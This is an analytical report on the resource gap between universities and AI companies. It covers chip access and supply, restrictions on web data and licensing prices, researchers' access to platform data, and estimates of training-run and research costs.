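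Universities can get access to custom chips through grants. Google's TPU Research Cloud gives the researchers it accepts free use of a pool of more than 1,000 TPU devices, and expects them to share their results through papers, open code or blog posts. Amazon's programme, Build on Trainium, began in November 2024 with $110 million for university research and a cluster of up to 40,000 chips. That $110 million is only 0.05% of the roughly $220 billion that Amazon expected to invest in 2026 alone, but for a group with eight A100s, even a small part of either pool is a large increase. Researchers can use the grants only on the donor's chips, so a student may spend weeks adapting code, and the donor gains people who know its tools. A laboratory that later loses the grant has to rent the same kind of chip or move its code back to GPUs.

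### One foundry and a long queue

Firms that design their own chips still need a manufacturer. Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD all depend on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for their leading AI chips, so custom designs reduce reliance on Nvidia but not on TSMC. According to TechSpot, Peter DeSantis, the executive in charge of Amazon's chips, told Bloomberg that the main challenge for Trainium4 would be getting enough supply from TSMC. Few firms could build their own plant, as Hooker cites an estimate of $7 billion for one in 2017.

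The processor also has to be packaged with memory. In a TPU v4, it sits in the centre of a package with four stacks of high-bandwidth memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC also does much of the specialised packaging that joins it to the processor. A shortage of memory or packaging can delay chips whose processors are ready. Millward notes that memory was expensive throughout the computer industry in 2026.

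Large customers deal with scarcity by ordering chips early. In late 2025, Jassy said that Project Rainier was for Anthropic and that he hoped other customers who wanted large Trainium clusters would get a chance with the next chip, Trainium3 (CRN, *Amazon Q3 Results*, 2025). A few months later, Amazon expected customers to commit to nearly all its Trainium3 supply by mid-2026. Customers had already reserved a significant part of Trainium4, about 18 months before it would be broadly available.

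A university seldom knows its computing budget 18 months ahead, and it cannot borrow $42 billion from a supplier. But a professor who wants eight chips for a week needs only a small part of a cluster, and a cloud company may be able to fit in that job when it has no room for a large one. The clearest effect on small buyers is the rise in GPU rental prices in early 2026. Scarcity plausibly also delays or stops university projects, but suppliers' statements cannot show this because they cover only the capacity that customers bought or reserved.

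### The hardware lottery

Custom chips might also affect which ideas researchers pursue. Hooker, then at Google, introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

The main historical example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but the field did not widely accept deep networks until decades later. Hooker largely blames the processors of the time, which moved data to and from memory through a single channel that large matrix multiplications quickly filled. GPUs suited the task. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

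Hooker argues that specialised chips make unusual ideas harder to pursue. Manufacturers want a market that will last, so they optimise for models that already make money. One example is the capsule network, a 2017 design meant to be better at recognising rotated objects. Barham and Isard found in 2019 that its operations ran reasonably well on conventional processors but very poorly on GPUs and TPUs. The example concerns chips built around matrix multiplication, whoever owns them, so it doesn't show a problem specific to large firms. A university with Nvidia GPUs would face the same obstacle. Hooker takes no position on whether capsule networks would have succeeded on better hardware, and acknowledges that such counterfactuals are hard to assess.

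*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Hardware makers now optimise for transformers, which could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage at once instead of adding one token at a time. The paper also notes that researchers progress faster when they concentrate on what runs well.

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies that researchers can influence hardware too, by writing algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available and so helping to create a market for them. This is realistic for a group that can get early access to a new chip. But a chip design costs tens of millions of dollars, and a user's influence over it probably depends on how many chips they will buy. Amazon already hopes to bring its chip designers and its own model teams closer together.

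Counts of papers give some idea of how uniform research hardware is. Air Street Press' *State of AI Compute Index v4 (June 2025)* found that Nvidia's chips accounted for nearly 90% of chip mentions in AI papers in the first months of 2025, down from 94% in 2023. The following year's update, *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), found that Nvidia's challengers were making some progress but had still not displaced it. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) surveyed authors about 312 papers and found that only 24 papers had used anything other than GPUs, some of them ordinary processors. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on its platform and found that TPUs were used mostly by Google, with a few other users.

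Custom chips are thus much more important in data centres than in published research. At least for researchers who publish, this goes against Hooker's prediction that hardware would become increasingly fragmented. Air Street Press suspects that large laboratories, the main users of custom chips, are publishing less, so the counts may understate the change. The near-uniformity of hardware in published research fits Hooker's broader argument, since researchers have few alternatives if an idea runs badly on Nvidia's GPUs. But it does not prove that any good idea failed for this reason, because the counts leave out projects that were abandoned before publication.

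State of AI tried a more direct comparison. It sorted 6,356 papers from the first five months of 2025 by chip and topic, and reported clear differences in the topics studied on different chips. But it kept combinations with as few as three papers and dropped topics whose share was within one percentage point of the average, which makes such differences easy to find. Even a real difference would have several possible causes. For example, Google's researchers are more likely than others to use TPUs and to work on problems that interest Google.

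## Data held by private firms

Two groups with the same chips can build very different models if one has data the other can't get. Work (2016), in *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning*, interviewed 12 researchers from universities and companies. One said that some projects were possible only in industry, because universities could not match its datasets and computers. Others in industry thought the advantage was smaller, since a result meant little until it held up on public datasets. That check has since weakened. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how much data they used for several of their largest models.

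### What firms hold and how it helps

People who use a search engine, a shop or a social network leave a record of what they clicked, bought, watched or skipped. A recommender system predicts which post a person will open, compares the prediction with what the person did, and adjusts its parameters. The person's action serves as the correct answer, so the company doesn't have to pay anyone to label examples.

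Conversations with AI products help language models in a similar way. When a user picks the better of two answers, or a programmer keeps one suggested line of code and deletes another, the developer can use that choice in post-training to make similar answers more likely. Conversations also show what people want from a model, which web text does not. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, compared C4, a widely used web dataset, with WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. WildChat's users wanted creative writing in more than 30% of conversations and news in fewer than 1%, yet news sites supplied nearly 40% of the text from C4's largest sources. (WildChat gathered its conversations on a site for programmers, so its users may not be typical.)

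Usage data grows with the number of users:

labelled examples per week = users × exchanges per user × share with feedback

Suppose each person has ten exchanges a week with a model and reacts to 1% of its answers. A product with 100 million users then yields 10 million labelled examples a week, while a university that recruits a thousand volunteers gets 100. A better model attracts more users, whose reactions improve it further.

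Each additional example improves a model less as the dataset grows. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) reports that language models improve as a power law in the amount of data, typically with an exponent between 0.3 and 0.5. With ten times as much data, the part of the error that more data can remove falls to between a half and a third of its previous level. A firm with a thousand times as many users as its rival therefore has an advantage, but one much smaller than a thousandfold. These exponents come from general training text, and feedback from users may behave differently.

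Firms also buy access to archives. Under a 2024 agreement, News Corp gives OpenAI current and archived articles from the Wall Street Journal, the Times of London and other papers, according to OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024). Such archives contain edited text, often behind a paywall, and new articles keep a product up to date after its main training ends.

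Expert-written tasks are useful mainly in post-training. A firm pays a doctor or an engineer to write a hard problem, with a worked solution or a list of points that a good answer must contain. The model either learns to imitate the solution, or it makes many attempts at the problem and training reinforces those that satisfy the list. Mercor, which recruits such experts for AI laboratories, had annual revenue of about $450 million by 2025, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that organises the labelling of data for AI developers.

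In a rare direct comparison of private and public data, Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google trained the same image-recognition model in 2020 separately on a public dataset of 14 million images and on JFT, a Google collection of about 300 million that outsiders cannot download. After further training on training examples from a standard benchmark, the model recognised 85.3% of the test images with the public data and 87.8% with JFT, which amounts to about a sixth fewer errors. Most of the gain may have come from JFT's size, and outsiders have since built larger collections. In 2022 LAION, a non-profit, released more than five billion links to captioned images.

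### Audits of the open web

Groups without private data depend on the public web, and mostly on Common Crawl, a non-profit that has published copies of web pages since 2008. Website owners can ask crawlers, the programs that download pages, to stay away by naming them in a file called robots.txt, but compliance is voluntary. Owners can also forbid crawling or AI training in their terms of service. These terms carry more legal weight, but most crawlers cannot read them.

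Longpre and colleagues audited about 14,000 web domains behind three open training datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They took the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text to each dataset (3,950 after removing duplicates) and a random 10,000 from the ten million domains that appear in all three. They used the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public store of old web pages, to collect each site's robots.txt file and terms of service month by month from January 2016 to April 2024.

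The team sorted the robots.txt files by severity, from no restrictions to a ban on the whole site. It counted a domain's text as restricted if the file fully barred at least one of seven organisations: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. Software classified the terms of service.

| Share of text restricted by robots.txt | 2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
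| All domains in the three datasets | about 1% | 5–7% |
| Largest domains | under 3% | 20–33% |
| News sites among the largest domains | 3% | nearly 45% |

Terms of service restricted 45–55% of the text in the three datasets, much more than robots.txt files did. The two often conflicted, and some sites that forbade crawling in their terms had no robots.txt file.

Counting a site as restricted if it bars any one organisation overstates the loss for most developers. Among C4's largest sources, sites that barred OpenAI supplied 25.9% of the text, compared with 9.8% for Google's AI crawler and 4.1% for Meta's. In addition, 4.5% of sites mistakenly barred Anthropic under names that the company did not recognise and did not block its real crawler.

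The restrictions also do not remove text from existing datasets, so a company that crawled the web before 2023 still has text that a newcomer that respects the new rules cannot collect. Universities face a further problem because few crawl the web on a large scale. More than 10,000 research articles reportedly cite Common Crawl's archive, but sites that supplied 13.3% of the text from C4's largest sources barred Common Crawl.

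Restrictions have continued to spread, although later audits use different samples, so their figures are not directly comparable with those from 2024. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) examined the million most visited websites in September 2025. Of these, 10.6% fully blocked OpenAI's training crawler, as did 25.2% of the top thousand. Among news outlets, 55.4% of those rated high for factual reporting fully blocked it, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. Several newspapers with OpenAI contracts allowed its crawler but blocked its competitors' crawlers.

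This pattern could leave open datasets with worse text, but the evidence is mixed. More than 20% of the text collected before 2024 for FineWeb-Edu, an open dataset of educational pages, came from domains that now bar Common Crawl from those pages. Yet Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found no decline in the educational quality of new web text. In their samples, the share good enough for FineWeb-Edu averaged 8.3% before 2022 and 9.7% afterwards.

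Ordinary websites restrict AI training much less often. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, crawled 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites in October 2026 and found opt-outs on 0.7% to 3.8% of them, depending on the country. In the Czech Republic, default settings chosen by web platforms accounted for 78% of the opt-outs, so a single company's decision can close thousands of small sites to AI training. Lawenda also found that the usual sampling method, which takes lists of sites from Common Crawl, missed about a third of Slovak opt-outs because those lists leave out sites that bar Common Crawl's crawler.

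Infrastructure companies have also begun to block crawlers. Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for more than 20% of the web, has blocked training crawlers by default on new customers' sites since July 2025, according to *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear). Its network can refuse requests even from crawlers that ignore a site's robots.txt instructions. Google had an advantage because it used one crawler for both search and AI, and few sites can give up their place in its search results. Cloudflare estimates that Google could therefore reach about twice as much information as other leading AI companies, though Cloudflare sells tools that block crawlers and so has an interest in the argument. *Your site, your rules* (Lee and Becker) announced that from 15 September 2026 a customer's block on training would also stop crawlers used for both training and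 search, including Google's, unless the customer opted out.

Public archives are under pressure too. In June 2026 an American publishers' association demanded that Common Crawl stop copying its members' pages and delete protected material (Southern, *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content*, 2026). The Guardian, the New York Times and Reddit have restricted the Wayback Machine because they fear AI companies take their text from it (Techdirt, *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is*, 2026). Longpre and colleagues needed that archive to trace eight years of changes, so each restriction also makes the next audit harder.

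These audits show which public pages a newcomer could legally collect, but they cannot measure private data, because firms rarely describe their conversation logs, purchased archives or expert-written tasks. An outsider therefore cannot calculate what share of a leading model's data was private, or how much worse the model would be without that private data.

### What data costs

Quartz (2026) and Oderinwale and Kazlauskas have collected the prices of some licensing deals, mostly from press reports and company filings.

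| Data | Buyer | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp's newspapers | OpenAI | more than $250 million over five years |
| Reddit's posts | Google | about $60 million a year |
| New York Times articles | Amazon | $20–25 million a year |
| HarperCollins non-fiction books | Microsoft | $5,000 per title |
| Unpublished videos | several AI companies | $1–4 per minute |
| Freepik's stock images | unnamed AI companies | 2–4 cents per image |

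At OpenAI's price, the News Corp archive would cost a university about $50 million a year. By Allen and Taufer's figures, that is more than three times what the median R1 university in most states spends on all its computing research.

Developers can afford books only in small numbers. A thousand titles at the HarperCollins price would cost $5 million and supply 100 million tokens, at roughly 100,000 tokens each. The 7-billion-parameter model in the earlier example needs 2 trillion tokens, or 20 million such books, which would cost $100 billion. No developer could pay that much for pre-training data, which is one reason free web text matters so much.

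A university could afford smaller image or video collections. A million stock images at Freepik's price would cost $20,000–40,000, much less than a machine with eight A100s. A thousand hours of video would cost $60,000–240,000. Collections of this size are enough to adapt an existing model to a specialized task, though a seller might refuse such a small order or charge more per item.

European universities have a legal advantage that may save them some of these costs. Article 3 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets research organisations copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them, and copyright holders cannot opt out. The right can cover journals and newspapers to which a university library subscribes, but it does not entitle researchers to get past a paywall or into a private database.

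Most of the data deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list are not exclusive, although Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, argue that technology firms are locking up data through exclusive agreements. Even News Corp, whose OpenAI deal Oderinwale and Kazlauskas class as exclusive, has since signed an agreement with Meta, reportedly worth up to $50 million a year according to the trade site Everything-PR (2026). Price probably keeps out more researchers than exclusivity does. The money also goes mainly to organisations that have gathered other people's work, and only seven of 24 major deals paid the original creators.

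Publishers are still signing licensing deals with AI companies. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reported a new multi-year deal in November 2026. But training is becoming a smaller part of such deals, according to *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (The Media Copilot, 2026). Quartz describes a shift towards paying publishers each time an AI product fetches an article to answer a question. A university without such a product has little use for that kind of contract.

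### Research access to platforms

Researchers also need private firms' data to study how platforms affect their users. The Twitter samples that boyd and Crawford criticized in 2012 were free. From 2021, Twitter let approved academics download up to 10 million posts a month without charge. In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, it announced the end of free access. The cheapest new package that covered the old allowance reportedly cost $42,000 a month.

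The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which campaigns for access to platform data, surveyed 167 researchers later that year. It counted 30 cancelled projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to other platforms, Reuters reported in November 2023. These counts are a minimum, because they leave out researchers who did not answer and projects that nobody started. The price may not explain every loss, since some researchers feared that the company would sue them.

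In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and academics used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, includes some data that CrowdTangle lacked, such as view counts. But applicants need approval through a University of Michigan data archive, most news organisations do not qualify, and researchers generally have to analyse the data inside a controlled system.

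Meta granted much deeper access for studies of the 2020 American election, in which 17 outside academics worked with its researchers. In one experiment with 23,377 Facebook users, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) reduced posts from like-minded sources in the treatment group's feeds by about a third for three months. They found no measurable effect on political attitudes. Outsiders could not have run this experiment alone, because only Meta could change the feeds.

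The academics had the final say over what the papers reported, and they registered their plans in advance. But Meta's employees handled the raw data, and the company decided which projects were possible. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, judged the results trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and advised against using it as a model.

A firm that controls a platform can change it during a study. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) later found that Meta had made emergency changes to its ranking algorithm around the election, which reduced the spread of untrustworthy news while the experiments were running. They criticized a companion experiment that compared Facebook's usual algorithm with a chronological feed. The comparison between the two groups remains valid for those months, but it may provide little evidence about the algorithm Facebook uses in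 ordinary times.

### The European Union's access rule

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some of this data. It applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can ask the platform directly for data that is already public, such as posts and their view counts. They apply to a national regulator for internal data. The regulator checks their independence, funding and security arrangements, and can then order the platform to provide access.

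The European Commission has enforced the public-data route, but slowly. In October 2025 it found provisionally that Meta's and TikTok's procedures were so burdensome that researchers often got partial or unreliable data. In December 2025 it fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for three breaches, including obstructing researchers' access. The fine came more than two years after the obligation took effect for the largest platforms, which is longer than many research grants last.

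Researchers have been able to apply for platforms' internal data only since 29 October 2025. Regulators have 80 working days to decide on an application, so the first deadlines fell in late February 2026, and the platform can then ask for changes to the request. Researchers could realistically receive internal data in 2026 at the earliest, and papers based on it will take longer.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act will do little for people who want to build models. It covers research into systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or children's health, and into measures against them. A university could use it to study how a recommender system affects teenagers, but not to collect a billion posts and train a competing language model.

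### Open training corpora

Outsiders who want to train a model can download large collections of text for free. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, released the first version of Dolma with 3 trillion tokens. FineWeb, from the company Hugging Face, has 15 trillion. Both are bigger than the 2 trillion tokens in the earlier example, so a university group would use up its computing time long before it had trained on all the text.

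Better filtering can partly make up for the lack of private data. To make FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face had a language model grade about half a million passages for educational value, trained a small classifier to imitate the grades, and kept only the passages that the classifier scored highly. Among small models trained on the same number of tokens, the filtered text raised scores from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

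Hugging Face used about 6,000 H100-hours to run the classifier over FineWeb, which would take a month on a machine with eight H100s. It used many times more to train small models for comparing filters. A university can download the resulting dataset for free but would struggle to repeat the process with new filtering rules.

The Common Pile, which Kandpal and colleagues released in 2025, avoids the dispute over consent by using only public-domain and openly licensed text. Its 8 terabytes come from 30 sources, including government documents, old books and computer code. Two 7-billion-parameter models trained on it performed about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of that size, which used unlicensed web text and similar amounts of computing. Those Llama models date from 2023, and newer models of similar size have trained on many times more text, so the result shows that licensed text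 is enough to train a useful model but not a leading one.

In a more recent example from Stanford HAI, OLMo 3.1 Think, an open model from the Allen Institute, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Stanford HAI attributes this to careful selection and cleaning of the data, but the model also went through long post-training, so the data alone cannot explain the result. Text written by other models is another possible substitute for private data. According to Stanford HAI's report, mixing it with human text can make pre-training five to ten times faster, but there is no definitive evidence that it can replace human text in large general models.

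Open corpora narrow the gap with private firms most for pre-training on general text. They help much less with post-training because they contain few records of how millions of people use an AI product and few of the costly tasks that experts write. Data is also a serious constraint for researchers with little interest in building chatbots, and in some surveys they rank it above compute.

### Hospitals and other public holders

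Some public institutions have valuable data but lack the chips to use it. *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* (Klosowski, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that has years of records on a rare condition and good reason not to share them. Such records have a high market value. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list a deal worth $200 million over three years for anonymised patient and genetic data from Tempus, a private company.

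Federated learning lets several hospitals train one model without pooling their records. Each hospital trains a copy on its own patients and sends only the changes in the model's parameters to a coordinator. The coordinator averages the changes and returns the updated model, and the hospitals repeat the process many times. Klosowski, who runs a company in this field, wants public agencies to fund such projects but acknowledges that an attacker can sometimes recover patients' details from the changes. Hospitals can reduce this risk by combining the changes so that the coordinator can't see each hospital's contribution.

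In 2022 Pati and colleagues used federated learning to train a model to outline brain tumours on scans from 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents. Its outlines of the part that surgeons would remove were 33% better than those of a model trained on public data alone. Federated learning does not solve the shortage of chips, because every hospital needs enough computing power to train its own copy of the model. Hospitals can manage this for a model that reads scans, but not for a large language model.

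The University of Florida is a public institution that had both the data and the computing power to train a large medical language model. Its researchers trained GatorTron, which has 8.9 billion parameters, on more than 90 billion words of text, most of it from the university's own patient records. They worked with Nvidia's engineers and used 992 A100s for about six days. A group with the same records but only eight A100s would need about two years.

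## Who trains large models, and what it costs

Universities now build very few of the AI models that Epoch AI lists as notable, though their share was much larger in the early 2010s. According to Stanford HAI's AI Index, companies built 87 of the 95 models listed for 2025, companies and universities together built five, academics built one on their own, and other organisations built the remaining two.

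### The register of notable models

OpenAI had 19 notable models in 2025, more than any other organization. Google had 12, Alibaba 11, Anthropic seven and xAI five. Tsinghua University had four, and Meta and the University of Illinois had three each. Academics built only one of the 95 models alone, so most of the universities' entries must be joint projects, and a university's name on a joint project does not show who paid for the chips. From 2014 to 2025, Google had 191 models, Meta 86 and OpenAI 59, while Stanford and Tsinghua, the leading universities, had 26 each.

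These counts are a poor measure of each developer's effort, because every model counts once however much computing it took. At the end of 2025, Anthropic used about two-thirds as much computing power as OpenAI but had just over a third as many models on the list. Part of that difference probably comes from how often each company chooses to release a new model.

Epoch AI's staff choose the models on its list by hand. A model can qualify because it improved on the best previous results, is heavily cited, has many users or is historically important. Large commercial systems have an advantage on most of these criteria. Setting a record on language tasks now usually takes a great deal of computing, and a model released in a company's popular product has users from the first day. A small model that a university group built to test a theory of learning would get on the list only if many other researchers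 adopted it.

Citations also take time to accumulate. The AI Index used a copy of the list from 12 February 2026, when a university model from late 2025 had been out for only a few months. Epoch AI keeps adding older models, so the academic count for 2025 may rise a little. Stanford HAI cautions that the list is "not a census". It also counts 5.6 million open-source AI projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. The list is good evidence about who builds the best-known systems, but not about who does AI research.

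The list also does not show why academics are missing from it. Groups that wanted to train a large model but could not pay for it are absent, as are groups that preferred to study how existing models work. Some of the people who might have trained such models at a university now do so at a company.

### What developers no longer publish

The developers of 80 of the 95 models did not release the training code, and only four models came with training code under an open-source licence. In 2020, about as many models had open training code as unreleased code. Companies made 45 of the 2025 models available through an API, the most common form of release, followed by open weights without restrictions on use.

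Training code records choices such as how fast to adjust the parameters and in what order to present the data. A group that has only the weights must rediscover those choices by experiment before it can train a similar model. Each experiment uses chips, so keeping the code secret makes a shortage of computing power a bigger obstacle.

The missing information also makes the register less reliable. The largest reported parameter counts have stayed near a trillion for three years, but Stanford HAI thinks this understates growth because several leading companies have stopped reporting them. When Epoch AI knows neither a model's size nor the hardware used to train it, it can estimate training compute by comparing the model's test scores with those of models whose compute it knows. This method assumes that more compute produces better scores, so its estimates cannot be used as evidence of how much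 compute improves a model.

### Pricing one training run

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed public account of costs. It covers 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten that had used the most training compute at the time.

Their preferred method treats chips as equipment that loses value. A developer still has its chips after a training run, but they are worth less because better ones have come out. The cost of the run is the value that the chips lost while they were busy with it, plus the electricity:

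hardware cost ≈ V × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.32

V is the value of one chip when training starts, including its share of the server and the network. The number of hours in a year is 8,760, and 0.32 is the annual rate at which the chip loses value, based on the historical improvement in computing per dollar. A new chip that costs $40,000, including its share of the other equipment, adds about $3,500 to the cost of a run that uses it for 100 days, or 2,400 hours.

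GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra were the two most expensive training runs in the study, costing $40 million and $30 million by this method. Buying the hardware for GPT-4 would have cost about $800 million. The smaller figure is the right one for judging whether a model earned back its cost, but the larger one better indicates how much a newcomer would have to raise before starting, unless it rented the hardware.

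Cottier and colleagues' second method estimates what it would cost to rent the chips. They multiplied each model's chip-hours by historical cloud prices and got totals about twice as high, on average, as those from the first method. They consider these totals too high for most frontier developers, which own their chips or negotiate private rates. A university that rents by the hour usually does neither.

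On average, AI chips made up 44% of the cost of a training run, other server components 29%, the network between servers 17% and electricity 9%. Although electricity is a small share of the cost, developers can still struggle to get enough of it.

The third method adds the cost of staff and experiments, and the team applied it to only four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. To estimate staff costs, they counted the contributors named on each paper and guessed how much of their time went into the project. For GPT-4 they assumed a median of 20% of full-time work and a median annual cost of $330,000 per person. On those assumptions, its 284 contributors equal about 57 full-time staff, who would cost about $19 million a year.

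| Share of total development cost | Four models, 2020–2023 |
|---|---|
| Computing hardware | 47–64% |
| Research and engineering staff, including shares in the company | 29–49% |
| Electricity | 2–6% |

The staff share is the least certain because it is very sensitive to the assumed workload. Gemini Ultra had 941 named contributors, and the team suspected that its estimate of 49% for that model was too high. Pay for top researchers has also risen far above the range the team used. Epoch AI later estimated that the most sought-after researchers earn more than $30 million a year, compared with about $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher. The estimates of training cost leave out the data centre's buildings and the purchase of training data, so the full cost was higher.

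The cost of a leading training run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9). If that growth continued, the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

### Estimates for newer models

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, provides a check on the trend. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Taking a middle value from each range gives

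63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

Combining the low values gives $130 million, and combining the high values gives $1.2 billion. Based on the trend that Cottier and colleagues found, a leading training run at that date would cost about $215 million, or $430 million at cloud prices, so the middle estimate for GPT-4.5 is close to this trend.

GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI, but this didn't mean that developing frontier models was getting cheaper. OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

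Companies' budgets give a better idea of the scale of spending in 2025 and 2026, although they don't show the cost of individual models. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025. About $4.1 billion went on computing for research and development, $2.7 billion on running models for customers, and the remaining $2.9 billion on staff and everything else.

OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If half of that went to research and development, as in 2025, and a tenth of that half to final training runs, as in 2024, the year's final runs would cost about $2.5 billion. Both shares could easily have changed, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

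Developers now commit to computing spending far in advance, as Anthropic's prospectus shows. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, more than five times the $141 billion it had raised from investors. Anthropic will have to earn or borrow most of the difference.

### The programme behind the run

A final training run produces the model that a company releases. Before it, developers test ideas on smaller models, generate artificial training data and train some models that they never release. Epoch AI estimated that renting the computing for the final runs of OpenAI's released models would have cost about a tenth of what OpenAI spent on training and research computing in 2024, which it put at $5 billion. Investor documents seen by journalists listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research computing, with the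 research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed that "several" meant two, so it counted $2 billion for research.

The documents dated from September 2024 and included projections for the last months of the year. The estimate also covered only one company. In January 2026 two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and had to publish their spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared those accounts with estimated costs for the companies' released models.

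| Developer | Period of spending | Computing for research and development | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |

At all three companies, final training runs took less than a quarter of the money. They probably made up a larger share of the computation, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, when jobs fail or researchers stop to look for errors. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million.

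Cottier and colleagues assumed that all the computing for a model came to between 1.2 and 4 times that of its final run, based on evidence from GPT-3, two other language models and Meta's general AI infrastructure. The company accounts imply a higher factor, between four and ten. The two ranges measure different things, since the company accounts include basic research and projects unrelated to any released model. But a company that wants to keep releasing competitive models has to pay for that work too.

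A follower may be able to skip some of the work that leaders do before their final training runs. It can read what the leaders publish, focus on methods known to work, or train its model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic has said that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. A follower should therefore spend a larger share of its budget on final runs than a leader does. MiniMax's share was larger, but Z.ai's was only slightly so, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to establish a pattern.

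The table compares the cost of a training run with the cost of a whole programme for two models, the 7-billion-parameter model from the earlier example and a rival to GPT-4.5. The smaller model needs about 59,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation. The table uses the same rental price as before, $2.12 an hour, and estimates the cost of each programme by dividing the cost of the run by MiniMax's share and by OpenAI's.

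| | 7-billion-parameter model | Rival to GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One successful run | $125,000 | $390 million |
| Programme, if final runs take 22.6% | $550,000 | $1.7 billion |
| Programme, if final runs take 9.6% | $1.3 million | $4.1 billion |

Many research universities could afford $125,000 for a single run, which is less than 1% of what the median R1 university in most states spends on computing research each year. Half a million dollars or more for one group's model is much harder to justify. None of these figures includes salaries. A university might need fewer experiments than MiniMax if it follows a published recipe, or more if it tests a new idea. No university could pay for the rival to GPT-4.5 from an ordinary research budget, even if every experiment worked the first time.

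The Chinese company DeepSeek reported a cost of under $6 million for its V3 model. That figure belongs in the top row because it excludes earlier research and experiments.

All these accounts record what particular developers spent, not the least that anyone could spend to get the same result. A company with plenty of chips has little reason to save on experiments when its competitors are about to release a model.

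### AI agents as a research expense

Researchers at AI companies now also use a lot of computing through AI agents, programs that write code, start experiments and check results with little supervision. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured this use inside the company. In October 2026, its median researcher's use of agents would have cost $2,400 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000.

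The agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, eleven times as long as before. More than two-thirds of researchers regularly had at least four agents working at once. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users spent as much as $23,000 a day.

An annual figure based on October may soon be out of date. The median was a little over $600 a day in mid-August, according to Fortune (2026), so it roughly quadrupled in about two months. Emberson found the same pace in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. At the October rate, a team of 100 such researchers would use $60 million of agent time a year, nearly twice what MiniMax spent on its final runs.

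For comparison, in 2023 the US National Science Foundation capped small grants in its core computer science programmes at a total of $600,000 for up to three years. Such a grant has to cover students, equipment and travel, but a year of agent use at the OpenAI median would use all of it. The same money would pay about 12 postdoctoral researchers for a year.

OpenAI does not pay list prices for its own models. Epoch AI considered a 50% margin on running models plausible for the company in 2024, and if that still held, the median researcher's agents would cost OpenAI about $300,000 a year. A university has to pay the list price or negotiate a discount, though it could also use cheaper models or give agents fewer tasks. A group with eight GPUs also could not run most of the experiments that several agents would propose in a day.

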